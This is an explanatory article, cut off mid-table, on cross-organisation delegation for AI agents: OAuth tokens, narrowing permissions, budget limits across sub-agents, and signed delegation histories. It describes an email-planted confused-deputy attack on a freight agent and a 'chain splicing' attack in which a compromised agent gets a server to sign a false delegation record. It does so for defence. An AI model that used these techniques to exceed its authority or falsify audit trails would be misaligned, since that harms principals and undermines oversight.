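# Delegating AI agent authority between organisations: narrowing permissions and preserving origin

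## Agents, principals and trust domains

An AI agent is software, usually with a language model at its core, that chooses its own steps towards a goal and calls tools, online services or other agents to carry them out. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that answers for what it does. An agent that books a lorry or files a customs form uses authority its principal delegated, and another system must decide whether to honour the request. That decision is mostly routine within one company. South (2025) judged that existing tools work well there, at least for agents that work while their user waits, in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. Those tools may fall short when an agent has to act in another company's systems.

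A company that receives an agent from another organisation did not build it and often cannot see who sent it. So the company has good reason to give the agent fewer permissions than it has in its own organisation, and to keep an accurate record of where the agent's authority came from.

For example, Ana is a buyer at a furniture maker, A, which lets her order up to €20,000. She lets her AI agent spend up to €10,000 of that on freight. The carrier, B, accepts bookings of up to €6,000 from outside agents but doesn't let them cancel bookings, and Ana's account at B covers only her own firm's shipments. B's agent then hires a customs broker, C, for the job, with a limit of €2,000. Each of these four limits comes from a different party, and no single computer system holds them all.

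### How a program acts for a user inside one company

A trust domain is the set of systems whose identities and permissions one organisation issues under its own keys. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines the term more loosely as a group of systems that share security controls and policies. The paper is a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It recommends naming each trust domain after an internet domain name that belongs to the organisation. A large firm may run several trust domains, such as one per department. A name identifies an agent only within its own trust domain, so a "freight-agent" at A and a "freight-agent" at B are different agents.

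The keys come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. Applying the private key to data produces a digital signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the data and the key. The check fails if even one digit of the data changes. A valid signature therefore shows which key signed a statement and that nobody has altered the statement since. It does not show that the statement is true or who owns the key. To establish who owns the key, a verifier has to start from public keys it already accepts, called trust anchors.

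A token is a protected data record, often signed, that states who may do what and until when. The authorization server is the service that issues tokens in a trust domain. The relying party is the system that receives a request and decides whether to honour it.

OAuth is the usual way of fitting these parts together. Before OAuth, a program that needed something from a user's account logged in with the user's password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists the problems with this: the program has to store the password, it gets far broader access than it needs, and the user can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also locks out every other program. If Ana's agent had her password, its limit would be €20,000 instead of €10,000. Password sharing has returned with agents. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards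 and Technology (NIST), describes people giving agents their personal and work logins as a common pattern.

OAuth puts a token in the password's place. For Ana, inside A's trust domain, it goes like this:

1. The agent asks Ana for permission, in practice by sending her browser to A's authorization server.
2. Ana logs in there, out of the agent's sight, and approves freight purchases up to €10,000. The agent gets back a temporary code as evidence of her approval.
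3. The agent identifies itself to the authorization server and hands in the code.
4. The authorization server checks both and issues an access token with an expiry time and a scope, meaning the actions, resources and limits that the token permits.
5. The agent sends the token to A's purchasing system along with its order.
6. The purchasing system, here the relying party, validates the token and places the order.

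Hardt's OAuth 2.0 text is a finished standard. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), its intended successor, is still a draft, like most of what people have written on agents and delegation. Anybody may submit an individual Internet-Draft, while a working-group draft is one that an IETF group has adopted. Either can change at any time and lapses after six months unless a new version appears. An RFC (Request for Comments) is the published result. RFCs on the standards track, including OAuth 2.0, have gone through public review and represent the consensus of the IETF.

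Hardt and colleagues point out that the authorization server applies A's policies once, when it creates the token, and the purchasing system then only has to check the token. It can query the authorization server or, if the token carries its contents under a signature, check it on its own. Either is easy when one company runs both the authorization server and the purchasing system. Scope values are also local, because OAuth defines none and each authorization server makes up its own, as a list of words separated by spaces. That format is poorly suited to a limit in euros, and NIST mentions an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, for finer permissions. Whatever word A picks for "freight up to €10,000" has no meaning in B's systems until the two organisations agree on one.

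### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

The simplest token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. If Ana's agent writes its token to a log file and a stranger reads the file, the stranger can buy freight until the token expires. Such leaks are common. NIST describes tokens and keys left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and adds that a bearer token does not prove the identity of whoever presents it.

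Tying a token to a key pair makes a copy of the token useless by itself. The token identifies the public key, the agent holds the matching private key, and the agent must prove that it does with a fresh signature. This is called proof of possession. OAuth has two standard methods for it. With DPoP, the agent sends a new signature with each request. With mutual TLS, it proves that it holds the key when the two machines set up their encrypted connection. The OAuth 2.1 draft recommends such methods but does not require them.

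The case for proof of possession is stronger between companies, because an agent that sends a bearer token to another company gives that company a working copy. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from August, requires proof of possession so that nobody can reuse a credential they have captured or relayed. The protection is fairly modest. It stops a thief who has only the token, but not one who also has the key, and it doesn't prevent an agent that has been tricked from signing a bad request.

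### Delegation and impersonation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 RFC by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues on trading one token for another, describes two ways a token can let an agent act for Ana. Under impersonation, the token names only Ana, so the relying party cannot tell that it is dealing with an agent. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both Ana as the subject and the agent as the actor who represents her. An impersonation token can still limit the agent's power through a narrow scope and a short lifetime.

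B's €6,000 ceiling and ban on cancelling apply to outside agents. If the token shows only Ana, B's systems apply the rules for customers without enforcing the ceiling, which gives the agent extra permission. If a booking later turns out to be a mistake, B also cannot tell from its logs whether Ana or her software made it.

South reports that agents' actions are currently often indistinguishable from their users', and wants flows in which an agent proves its delegated scope while remaining visibly distinct from the person it represents. The standard by Jones and colleagues allows tokens that name both parties, but whether a server issues them depends on its authorization policy, so a company that wants its records to show delegation has to configure its systems to do so.

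### At the carrier and at the broker

Suppose A's authorization server correctly issues a token that names both Ana and her agent, with proof of possession, and the agent sends it to B with a booking. The token is signed with one of A's keys. Unless that key is among B's trust anchors, B's relying party has no basis for trusting the token.

Suppose further that B does accept A's keys. Four requests then come out as follows.

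| Request from Ana's agent | Ana's grant (€10,000, freight) | B's rule for outside agents | Ana's account at B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book €5,000 for A's chairs | within it | within it | covers it | accepted |
| Book €8,000 for A's chairs | within it | over €6,000 | covers it | refused |
| Book €3,000 for another firm's goods | within the amount | within it | does not cover it | refused |
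| Cancel an earlier booking for A's chairs | unclear | forbidden | covers it | refused |

A's authorization server could not have worked out the last column. The €6,000 ceiling is B's to set and to change, and the list of shipments that Ana's account covers sits in B's records. B is no better placed without help from A. Had Ana given her agent only €4,000, that lower figure would be the one that binds, and B can learn it only from what A's side sends. (What "lower" or "narrower" means once permissions involve more than a single number takes some care to define.)

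The €3,000 booking for another firm's goods is within both limits on the agent, but B must still refuse it. Reece treats this as two independent questions: whether the agent may perform this class of action at all, and whether its principal is entitled to the particular thing the action affects. A carrier that checks only the first is exposed to the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. An outsider could put another firm's shipment number in an email that Ana's agent reads. Because the agent may book freight, it would make the booking, and B would move goods that Ana has no right to move. Letting the agent inherit everything Ana may do would prevent this, but anyone who took over the agent would then have all of Ana's powers.

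B could also open a separate account for Ana's agent, which may be sensible for one valued customer. But the account would hold only B's limits, not Ana's €10,000 limit. To do the same for all its customers, B would need a separate account for each of their agents.

C is in an even weaker position. Its request comes from B's agent, so C needs B's keys just to check the €2,000 limit. A's login system has never issued anything for C's use, and perhaps nobody at A has heard of C. B's authorization server can confirm that the agent belongs to B, but without something signed by A, it cannot prove that a buyer at A started the job. A customs broker may well care whose goods it is clearing. No one has all the records, because A has those of the first grant, B has those of the booking and the hiring, and C has those of the clearance.

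### The general problem

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, made the early case for authenticated delegation. They argue that a third party must be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions its actions need. In one of their examples, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settle a patient's claim, and an impostor could pose as the hospital to file false claims. They propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth that handles user login. The user registers the agent with the service that vouches for the user's identity, then issues a delegation token that outsiders can check with that service. This might be enough for Ana's agent at B, but it leaves B dependent on an identity service that somebody else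 runs.

Reece considers the harder case, in which one agent passes part of its authority to a second, which passes part of that to a third, over any number of hops. The organisations along the way have no common administrator and often no prior agreement. The last organisation should still be able to decide whether to allow a request without calling back to the origin each time, because the call takes time, fails whenever the origin's servers are down, and reveals to the origin where and when others are using its authority. Reece finds no widely deployed mechanism that does all of this while also allowing an organisation to withdraw authority and reconstruct events later.

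That is one consultant's assessment, not the working group's, although South's white paper also names cross-domain work and chains of sub-agents as weak spots. It also poses a hard version of the problem, because many companies that trade with each other already have an agreement. A and B have one, since Ana holds an account at B, and they could settle on keys and vocabulary by contract, but A and C have no such agreement.

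Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco. It came up in the OAuth and WIMSE groups and in a separate session on agent delegation and traceability. Flanagan doubts that identity is always the right thing to ask for. Knowing which software is making a request reveals little about whether it is allowed to, and it is sometimes possible to establish that an agent has authority without learning who gave it. C needs to know that the €2,000 is good and whose goods are in the container, but it can probably clear a load of chairs without knowing Ana's name.

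## What it means for one permission to be narrower than another

Permissions that are single numbers are easy to compare. A limit of €6,000, for example, is narrower than one of €10,000. But a freight booking also has a destination and a shipper, and a grant may cover several kinds of action. Suppose Ana's agent may book up to €10,000 of freight to Hamburg or Rotterdam, and it starts a sub-agent and lets it book up to €6,000 of freight to any port in Europe. The sub-agent has a lower spending limit, but it can ship to Antwerp, which Ana's agent cannot. Attenuation means passing on authority that is equal to or narrower than the authority held, so this grant is not attenuation because it adds destinations.

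### Permissions as sets of calls

An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that some system makes available to it. With each call it sends arguments, such as an amount and a destination. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, writes C(T) for the set of all pairs of a tool and its arguments that a token T permits. (This C stands for capability and has nothing to do with the customs broker.) An agent that holds a parent token can derive a child token from it and pass that on. The child is a valid attenuation if

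C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

The parent permits every call that the child permits. The two sets of permitted calls may be equal, so an agent can pass on all of its authority. Niyikiza's text is an individual Internet-Draft from June 2026, due to expire on 17 December.

If each token in a chain permits a subset of what the previous token permits, the last token permits a subset of what the first permits, however many agents lie between them. A relying party therefore only has to compare each token with the one before it.

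Sometimes neither of two sets contains the other. Ana's grant includes an €8,000 booking, which B's rule for outside agents excludes. If B's rule also lets outside agents buy cargo insurance, which Ana never authorised, neither permission is narrower than the other. The agent can then make only the calls that both permit, which form the intersection of the two sets. An intersection is always a subset of each original set, so it is a convenient way to build a narrower permission. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), infrastructure outside the agent computes each agent's scope as the intersection of the previous agent's scope and what the agent's own role allows. A relying party in another company can't assume the computation was correct, so it still has to compare the child permission with its parent.

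### Comparing sets that nobody can list

The two sets are too large to compare by listing their members. There are about a million amounts in whole cents below €10,000, each of which can be paired with any destination, and a free-text field for delivery instructions can hold a practically unlimited number of values. A token therefore carries a constraint for each argument, such as "at most 6,000", and the relying party uses a rule to compare the two constraints without testing individual values.

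Above all, such a rule has to be sound, meaning that if it accepts a pair of constraints, every value that passes the child's must also pass the parent's. It may still refuse a child that really is narrower. This asymmetry seems right, since a wrong refusal makes a booking fail, while a wrong acceptance gives an agent power that nobody granted. Niyikiza also requires that the comparison always finish and that two independent implementations always reach the same answer. The last requirement matters a good deal between companies, because B and C run different software and have to agree on whether the same token is valid.

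The comparison starts with the tools. A child may leave out a tool that the parent lists but may not add one, and the names must match character for character. Then come the arguments. These are the rules for the four commonest constraints:

| Child's constraint | What it permits | The relying party accepts it if | A child that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | one value | the parent has the same exact value, a range that contains it or an allowed list that includes it | parent: Hamburg; child: Rotterdam |
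| Range | numbers between two bounds, either of which may be missing | both bounds are at least as tight as the parent's | parent: at most 10,000; child: at least 100, with no upper bound |
| Allowed list | only the values on the list | the parent's list includes every value on it | parent: Hamburg, Rotterdam; child: Hamburg, Antwerp |
| Excluded list | everything except the values on the list | it excludes everything the parent excludes | parent excludes air; child excludes only sea |

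Adding entries to an excluded list narrows a permission, whereas adding them to an allowed list widens it. If the parent allows only Hamburg and Rotterdam, and the child's constraint excludes Rotterdam, the relying party must refuse the child's constraint because, taken by itself, it permits every port except Rotterdam, including Antwerp and Shanghai. This is easy to miss because a human reader would probably read the two constraints together and conclude that only Hamburg remains.

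The relying party must also refuse any pairing of constraint types for which the draft has no rule, so it rejects some permissions that really are narrower. For example, if the parent excludes air freight and the child permits exactly "road", the child is narrower, but the token fails because there is no rule for an exact value under an excluded list. An allowed list of €1,000 and €2,000 under a range of up to €6,000 fails for the same reason. The relying party also refuses any constraint type it doesn't recognise, because skipping it would remove a restriction that the issuer meant to impose.

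An issuer can also join constraints with "and" or "or", which makes the comparison harder. For "and", the relying party has to match each of the parent's conditions with a separate condition in the child that is at least as strict, and it may have to try several pairings before one works.

Niyikiza calls these rules novel and says that formal verification is in progress. An automated search found no counterexamples in cases of up to eight constraints and eight values. This is not a proof, but it is decent evidence for small tokens, and most tokens are probably small.

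### A restriction that fails for being extra

Once a token constrains any argument of a tool, the relying party refuses any call that includes an argument not on the token's list of arguments or omits one that is. A child token must therefore keep exactly the same argument names as its parent.

Suppose that A and B have agreed on what to call things (a problem in its own right) and that Ana's agent holds a token with these permissions:

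- `book_freight`, with an amount of at most 10,000, a destination of Hamburg, Rotterdam or Antwerp, and "A" as the shipper
- `get_quote`, with no constraints

The agent gives a sub-agent a token for `book_freight` alone, with an amount of at most 6,000, the destination Hamburg and the shipper "A". The relying party accepts the token because the parent has the same tool and argument names, and each value is within the parent's limits. The maximum of 6,000 is below the parent's 10,000, Hamburg is on the parent's allowed list, and the shipper is the same.

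If the agent also requires the mode of transport to be "road", the relying party refuses the new token, even though it adds a restriction. Every call under the new token has to state a mode, and the parent permits no call that states one. The two tokens therefore permit no bookings in common, so the child's set of bookings cannot be a subset of the parent's. Dropping the shipper constraint would fail for a similar reason, because the child would then permit only calls without a shipper, and the parent requires one. To let the agent restrict the mode later, A has to include the mode in the first token with a wildcard, a constraint that accepts any value. If the parent sets no constraints on a tool, as with `get_quote`, the child may add any constraints.

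*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), a similar Internet-Draft from September, allows the "road" restriction that Niyikiza's rules reject. It requires a child token to keep all of its parent's constraints but lets it add new ones. Both drafts are consistent with the subset definition, but they treat arguments that a token doesn't mention differently. Niyikiza's rules forbid every call that uses such an argument, while Asor's allow them all. Asor wants the two drafts to converge. Until they do, two companies have to choose one reading before they can agree on whether one token is narrower than another.

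The definition also covers only calls, not their effects. B may forbid outside agents to cancel bookings but offer a `change_booking` tool that accepts a quantity of zero. Setting the quantity to zero amounts to a cancellation, but comparing tokens will not reveal this. Niyikiza leaves it to the tool to determine what a permitted call does and to which resource, so B has to design its tools with the limits in mind.

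### Words that have no order

Most OAuth systems use plain scope words, such as "read" or "freight", instead of constraints of this kind. These words have no built-in order. Deleting a word from the list narrows the permission, but a program has no way to determine whether one word includes another, such as whether "read" includes "read-invoices" or "admin" includes "read". People guess from the English and may guess wrong. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, gives the example that permission to read one customer's case is narrower than permission to read all support records, but only because of what the words mean. Anyone who applies the architecture has to define how scopes compare.

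One fix is to build the order into the names. In Asor's draft, scopes are segments separated by dots, and a final asterisk covers everything below that point. So `crm.*` covers `crm.read` and `crm.x.y.z`, but not `crm` itself or `crmx.read`. A relying party can apply this rule without knowing what the names mean, but the rule gives sensible results only if the names are chosen well. If B names its cancellation permission `freight.cancel`, anyone who holds `freight.*` can cancel, and if B adds `freight.insure` next year, any `freight.*` tokens that are still valid will cover that too.

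Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, a paper from a Huawei research centre, look at the whole range of ways in which a person may want to limit an agent. They distinguish six types of delegation:

- **Full:** the agent can do anything the person can.
- **Scoped:** the agent can take only some of the person's actions, or use only some of the resources.
- **Conditional:** the authority holds only in certain circumstances, for example while the agent runs inside the company network.
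- **Temporal:** the condition is a period of time.
- **Depth-bounded:** the authority can pass on through at most K further agents, so K = 0 forbids passing it on.
- **Group:** the delegation counts only if several people approve it, such as two out of three.

Scoped delegation matches the subset definition almost exactly. Conditional and temporal delegation fit it too, as long as the child's set lies inside the parent's in all circumstances and at all times. This is why Niyikiza has a separate rule that a child token may not expire later than its parent. The relying party also has to compare depth limits separately, because two tokens can permit exactly the same calls while only one allows its holder to delegate further. Group approval is a condition on how the grant is made, not a property of the permitted calls. Ibrahim and Li's model covers depth only for small fixed values of K, and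 it relies on an outside check to count approvals.

Ibrahim and Li concede that narrowing requires ordering scopes by meaning, that such orderings are specific to each domain, and that their model doesn't supply a general one. The model can instead use an organisation's resource hierarchy, where a document lies in a folder, the folder in a workspace and the workspace in the organisation. A central service stores these relations and the delegations in one graph. When an agent requests a document, the service looks for a person who may open it, an unbroken chain of delegations from that person to the agent, and an active session of the agent in the right part of the hierarchy. Ibrahim and Li prove that no agent gets access without all three. In tests with up to about 786,000 relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, although the average check in the largest cases took about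 twice as long as without agents.

This would suit B's internal systems. It is less useful between A, B and C, because the service has to be in a single trust domain that every agent can reach. The proof also shows only that each agent's permissions are within those of some person, which is weaker than showing that each agent has no more permissions than the agent before it.

Niyikiza's draft handles domain-specific meaning by letting people register new constraint types, each with its own comparison rule. It gives file paths as an example. As text, `/data/../secrets` begins with `/data`, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so the path leads out of that folder. A sound rule has to resolve the dots before comparing paths. Freight has some similar structure, since a port lies in a country and a shipment belongs to an account. But people in the trade have to decide whether permission to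 negotiate a price is narrower than permission to book, or simply different.

### Two valid limits that add up to too much

The comparisons so far are between one child and one parent. Agents often start several sub-agents at once, which engineers call fan-out, and the subset definition is incomplete for that case.

Say Ana's agent has two loads to move. It starts a road sub-agent and a sea sub-agent and gives each a token for freight of up to €6,000. Both tokens are valid because €6,000 is below the €10,000 limit. The road sub-agent books €6,000 of freight with B, and the sea sub-agent books €6,000 with another carrier, D, so together they spend €12,000 and exceed the limit.

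Neither carrier made a mistake. Under Niyikiza's scheme, a relying party checks each call against one path of tokens, from the first grant to the agent making the call. B saw the path to the road sub-agent and D saw the path to the sea sub-agent, and neither path includes the other sub-agent.

The subset relation also held throughout, since Ana's agent could have made either booking itself. A set records which calls an agent may make, and making a call doesn't remove it from the set. Even a single agent with a single token could book €6,000 twice, because the tokens don't limit how often an agent acts. If all the bookings went to B, B could add them up, but with fan-out they may go to companies that don't know about each other.

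Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe limiting scope and conserving a budget as independent problems. Copying a narrow permission to two sub-agents does not widen its scope, but both may spend the same last dollar. Zhu and Wang cite an earlier study, *Token Budgets*, that documents 63 budget overruns in production systems.

Putting a budget in the token does not solve the problem by itself. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) puts a dollar budget in the first token as a ceiling for the whole chain. But as Zhu and Wang point out, the figure is a ceiling for each token, not a running balance. A signed token could hardly hold a running balance, because the token cannot change and the balance changes with every payment. Asor leaves any limit on fan-out to the infrastructure that issues the tokens.

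### Splitting the budget or sharing a counter

One remedy is to divide the money in advance. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires that the budgets of sub-agents working at the same time add up to no more than the parent has left. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend and improve themselves, treats a sub-agent's budget as a loan. It refuses a loan larger than the parent's remaining budget and returns the loan to the parent when the sub-agent retires. Ana's agent might give each sub-agent a total budget of €5,000. If each sub-agent deals with only one carrier, that carrier can track the sub-agent's spending without contacting anyone.

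Dividing the limit this way leaves money unused. If the road load costs €6,000 and the sea load €2,000, the total is well within Ana's limit, but the road booking fails because it exceeds its sub-agent's share. More money goes unused as the number of sub-agents grows, since ten of them would get €1,000 each even if eight had nothing to do.

Something other than Ana's agent also has to enforce the split. If the agent can issue tokens to its sub-agents and is confused or compromised, it can issue two for €6,000 each, and both will pass inspection. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, assigns enforcement to a separate component. That component accepts a new sub-agent only after reserving the sub-agent's limits out of the parent's remaining budget, and it deducts each of the sub-agent's payments from the parent's budget too.

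The other remedy is a single counter for the whole €10,000, which every booking must draw on before it goes ahead. Bookings of €6,000 and €2,000 then both succeed. But if both sub-agents read "€10,000 left" at the same moment and each then books €6,000, they overspend by €2,000. The check and the deduction must therefore be atomic, meaning they happen as one step that no other request can interrupt.

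*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT, describes a counter of this kind for payments. A ledger reserves the amount before the system issues a credential, which works only once and for one exact transaction. In the paper's example, an agent may pay approved vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. Two proposals for $4,000 each arrive together when $5,000 of the month's allowance is left. Each is within the limit for a single payment, but the remaining allowance covers only one. The ledger processes them one after the other, reserves the money for one and refuses the other. The example is an illustration, not a test, but database designers have long used reservations to keep shared totals within limits.

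The three arrangements compare as follows for Ana's two loads:

| Arrangement | Road €6,000, sea €6,000 | Road €6,000, sea €2,000 | If the sub-agents and carriers lose contact with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two limits of €6,000 | both succeed, €2,000 over the limit | both succeed | both can still book |
| A split of €5,000 each | both fail | the road booking fails | both can still book |
| A shared counter of €10,000 | the later one fails | both succeed | neither can book |

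A shared counter requires the call to the origin that Reece hoped to avoid, because B and D, or the sub-agents acting for them, have to reach a ledger that A presumably runs. The loss of privacy hardly matters for a spending limit, since A will get the bill anyway, but the calls still add delay and depend on A's servers.

No design avoids the trade-off in the table's last column. Zhu and Wang prove that an agent that has lost contact can safely spend only money set aside beforehand for it alone. Suppose €6,000 is left and the road and sea sub-agents cannot reach each other or the ledger. Neither can tell whether the other has already spent the money, so if both are free to spend it, sometimes both will.

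Zhu and Wang's own protocol combines the two remedies. Each agent gets its own exclusive budget, and agents can transfer unused money while they are in contact. It is hard to tell which money is unused. For example, a grant might allow two payments, one by each of two agents. The second agent makes its payment. The first sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling software stops waiting and returns the money to the pool. The second agent spends that money, and then the first agent's payment goes through after all, making three payments on a grant of two. Waiting longer doesn't help, because a payment that never happened looks the same as one whose confirmation is late. The protocol therefore treats the money as spent until there is either an authenticated receipt or proof that the payment did not happen and no longer can. If neither ever arrives, the money stays out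 of use permanently.

The protocol kept to its limit when Zhu and Wang crashed the software at awkward moments and repeated or delayed its messages. But it depends on every payment passing through a gateway that enforces the rules. An agent that can also pay by another route, such as a browser session in which Ana is still logged in, can exceed the limit. Between companies, B and D would both have to run such gateways.

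A shared ledger would be excessive for Ana's two loads. Her agent can get quotes first and then split the budget to match, say €6,000 for the road and €2,000 for the sea, provided that something at A checks the sum. A ledger makes more sense for a monthly limit that covers many suppliers, or for an agent that starts sub-agents as it works and cannot predict what each will need.

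## Recording where an agent and its authority came from

When a request about Ana's chairs reaches C, the broker needs to know where it came from. That can mean four different things: which software is acting, which organisation runs it, who granted the authority, and for which principal the agent acts. Within one company, a single login often settles all four. Between companies, C can know any one of them without the others:

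| What C knows | How C might learn only that | What C still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The software | the request gives the name and version of a commercial freight agent | which of the many firms that use the product sent the request, on whose authority and for whom |
| The organisation running it | the connection uses one of B's keys | which of B's agents it is, who authorised the job and for which customer |
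| The grantor | a bearer token for €2,000 of customs work has the signature of B's agent | which program is presenting the token, who runs that program and whose goods are involved |
| The principal | the shipping papers name Ana as the buyer | who sent the papers, and whether Ana or anyone else authorised it |

The grantor and the principal are easy to confuse. B's agent is the grantor because it set C's limit of €2,000, but the work is for Ana, the principal. It can also be unclear whether "the software" means a program or one running copy of it. Flanagan reports that a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed how loosely people have treated this distinction. C needs to know the product and version if a new release of the freight agent doubles every quantity, and the specific copy if an attacker has taken one over.

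Flanagan considers liability perhaps the best reason to identify agents. If a customs bill goes unpaid, C needs to know who the principal is and which organisation is behind the agent, and the software's name is little help.

### Subjects and actors

A token consists of claims, each of which is a name with a value. In RFC 8693, the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, the `sub` claim names the subject and the `act` claim names the actor. A's authorization server might issue this token to Ana's agent for use at B (leaving out the scope and expiry time):

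```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.a.example",
  "aud": "https://api.b.example",
  "sub": "ana@a.example",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://auth.a.example",
    "sub": "freight-agent"
  }
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer and `aud` is the audience, the system that should accept the token. B's agent then takes over the job and exchanges this token for one that it can use at C. If B's authorization server keeps the claims it received, which depends on its policy, it puts the old `act` inside a new one:

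```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.b.example",
  "aud": "https://api.c.example",
  "sub": "ana@a.example",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://auth.b.example",
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": {
      "iss": "https://auth.a.example",
      "sub": "freight-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the innermost identifies the earliest. Each actor has its own `iss` because agents' names are local to a trust domain.

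From this token, C can identify the principal (Ana), the software (the booking agent) and, roughly, the organisation that runs it (the one whose server vouches for the agent's name). The token has no claim for the grantor. C can infer from the nesting that the freight agent passed the job to the booking agent, but not which permissions it passed on. Even counting the layers is unreliable, because the booking agent may appear twice if it exchanges its token twice, and the standard doesn't specify whether the server should merge the two entries.

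Jones and colleagues require relying parties to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". This rule makes sense because the inner layers that name those actors are ordinary text in a token that only B signed, so C has only B's word that A's freight agent was involved. If C gave better terms to any request with that agent in its history, anyone who could get B's server to write the agent's name into a token would get those terms.

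Even an accurate history shows only that the freight agent once held the job, not that it approved the booking agent's current request. If being listed in the history counted as a reason to grant the request, every later agent could use the freight agent's authority, which is the confused deputy problem again.

The rule also stops C from refusing a request because it passed through an agent that C distrusts. Losing that check matters less than it might seem, because it would mostly catch honest companies, since a dishonest one would leave the distrusted agent out of the record.

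### A chain made from two delegations

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya described to the OAuth group's mailing list a way to get an honest authorization server to sign a false delegation history. Chhaya (2026) calls this chain splicing in *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. It exploits token exchanges that take both a subject token, for the party on whose behalf the agent acts, and an actor token, for the party that will act. The server must validate each token, but the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same delegation.

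Suppose that Bruno, who works for a bookseller, also has goods in transit, and that his agent has given a job to a storage agent at a warehouse company, W. The storage agent has nothing to do with Ana. An attacker has taken over B's booking agent, which legitimately holds a token for Ana's job. The splice goes like this:

1. The booking agent gets hold of a credential that identifies the storage agent. It might find one in a shared log, or the storage agent might hand one over if it is in on the attack.
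2. The booking agent sends B's authorization server Ana's token as the subject token and the storage agent's credential as the actor token.
3. The server checks both signatures and finds both tokens valid.
4. The server issues a new token, properly signed, that names Ana as the subject, the storage agent as the current actor and the booking agent as an earlier one.

W's storage agent now appears to act for Ana. A relying party might let it move her chairs, and if they disappear, W will appear responsible in the logs.

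The new record is false if the booking agent stole the credential, because the storage agent took no part. If the two agents are working together, the record is accurate, because the booking agent has passed Ana's job to the storage agent, but nobody allowed the transfer. Chhaya treats both as the same attack, but preventing theft requires proof that the recipient took part, while preventing collusion requires a rule about who may receive the job.

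Chhaya rates the weakness as critical for systems that use the chain in authorization decisions, audits or policy. The standard already calls earlier actors informational, but Chhaya argues that auditors will rely on whatever is in the logs, and that companies increasingly use the history to check whether a human was involved or how many agents a request passed through. That seems right about how people use logs. However, Chhaya based the analysis on the text of the standard, with help from AI tools, and doesn't report testing it against a running server. Jones and colleagues also let servers check who may receive a delegation, so a carefully configured server may already refuse the splice.

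### What each grant has to contain

Chhaya's simplest fix uses `may_act`, an optional claim in RFC 8693 that lists who may act for the token's subject. If Ana's token lists only the booking agent, the server can refuse to combine it with the storage agent's credential. However, agents often choose their helpers partway through a job, so A would have to guess the helpers in advance or list so many that the claim excludes hardly anyone. Chhaya also points out that the claim can confirm the actor's identity but can't show whether its credential comes from the same delegation.

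Another repair is to require that each step be taken by the party to which the previous step was addressed. Ana's token is addressed to the booking agent, so the server would accept only the booking agent as the next actor. This blocks the splice with W's storage agent and needs no list.

Comparing names doesn't help if two jobs pass through the same agents, though. Suppose B's booking agent hires C's clearance agent for both Ana's chairs and Bruno's books. The names in both steps are the same, so comparing them won't reveal that someone has swapped the steps.

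Each step therefore has to identify the particular grant that it continues, which it can do with a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a piece of data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. If the grant to C contains the hash of the grant that B received for Ana's job, it can't be attached to the grant for Bruno's. (The same link matters for tokens that agents narrow themselves, where an attacker may try to substitute a different parent.)

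To exclude splicing, then, each grant needs to contain the following, with the grantor's signature over all of it:

- the hash of the previous grant or, in the first grant, the principal's name
- the recipient's public key
- the permissions, the relying party they are for and the expiry time

The relying party must also require an agent to prove that it holds the matching private key, so that the booking agent can't use a copy of the storage agent's credential. If the signed data doesn't include the permissions, someone could use a genuine record that B's agent received Ana's job to claim any amount.

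These links also keep the principal the same along the whole chain. Ana's name is in the first grant, which A signed. If B's agent changed it to Bruno's, A's signature would fail, and the hash in the next grant would no longer match. For delegation between organisations, Reece requires that a relying party be able to verify that agents along the way have not altered the principal's identity. Reece judges that token exchange gives relying parties no way to verify this.

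An agent can still present a genuine chain that comes from the wrong person. B's booking agent holds valid grants for both Ana and Bruno, and it could present Bruno's when asking C to release Ana's container. Every signature and hash would be correct, so C would have to check separately whether Bruno has a right to that container. The booking agent can also deliberately pass Ana's job to W's storage agent, unless A has forbidden further delegation, but its signature in the record would show that it did so.

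### The delegation_chain claim

*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft from March, proposed adding a signed record of every step to the token. A longer version, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), followed at the IETF in June as an individual Internet-Draft and is due to expire on 8 December 2026.

The proposed `delegation_chain` claim accompanies `act` and doesn't replace it. It is a list of records, with the newest first:

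| | Nested `act` claims | `delegation_chain` |
|---|---|---|
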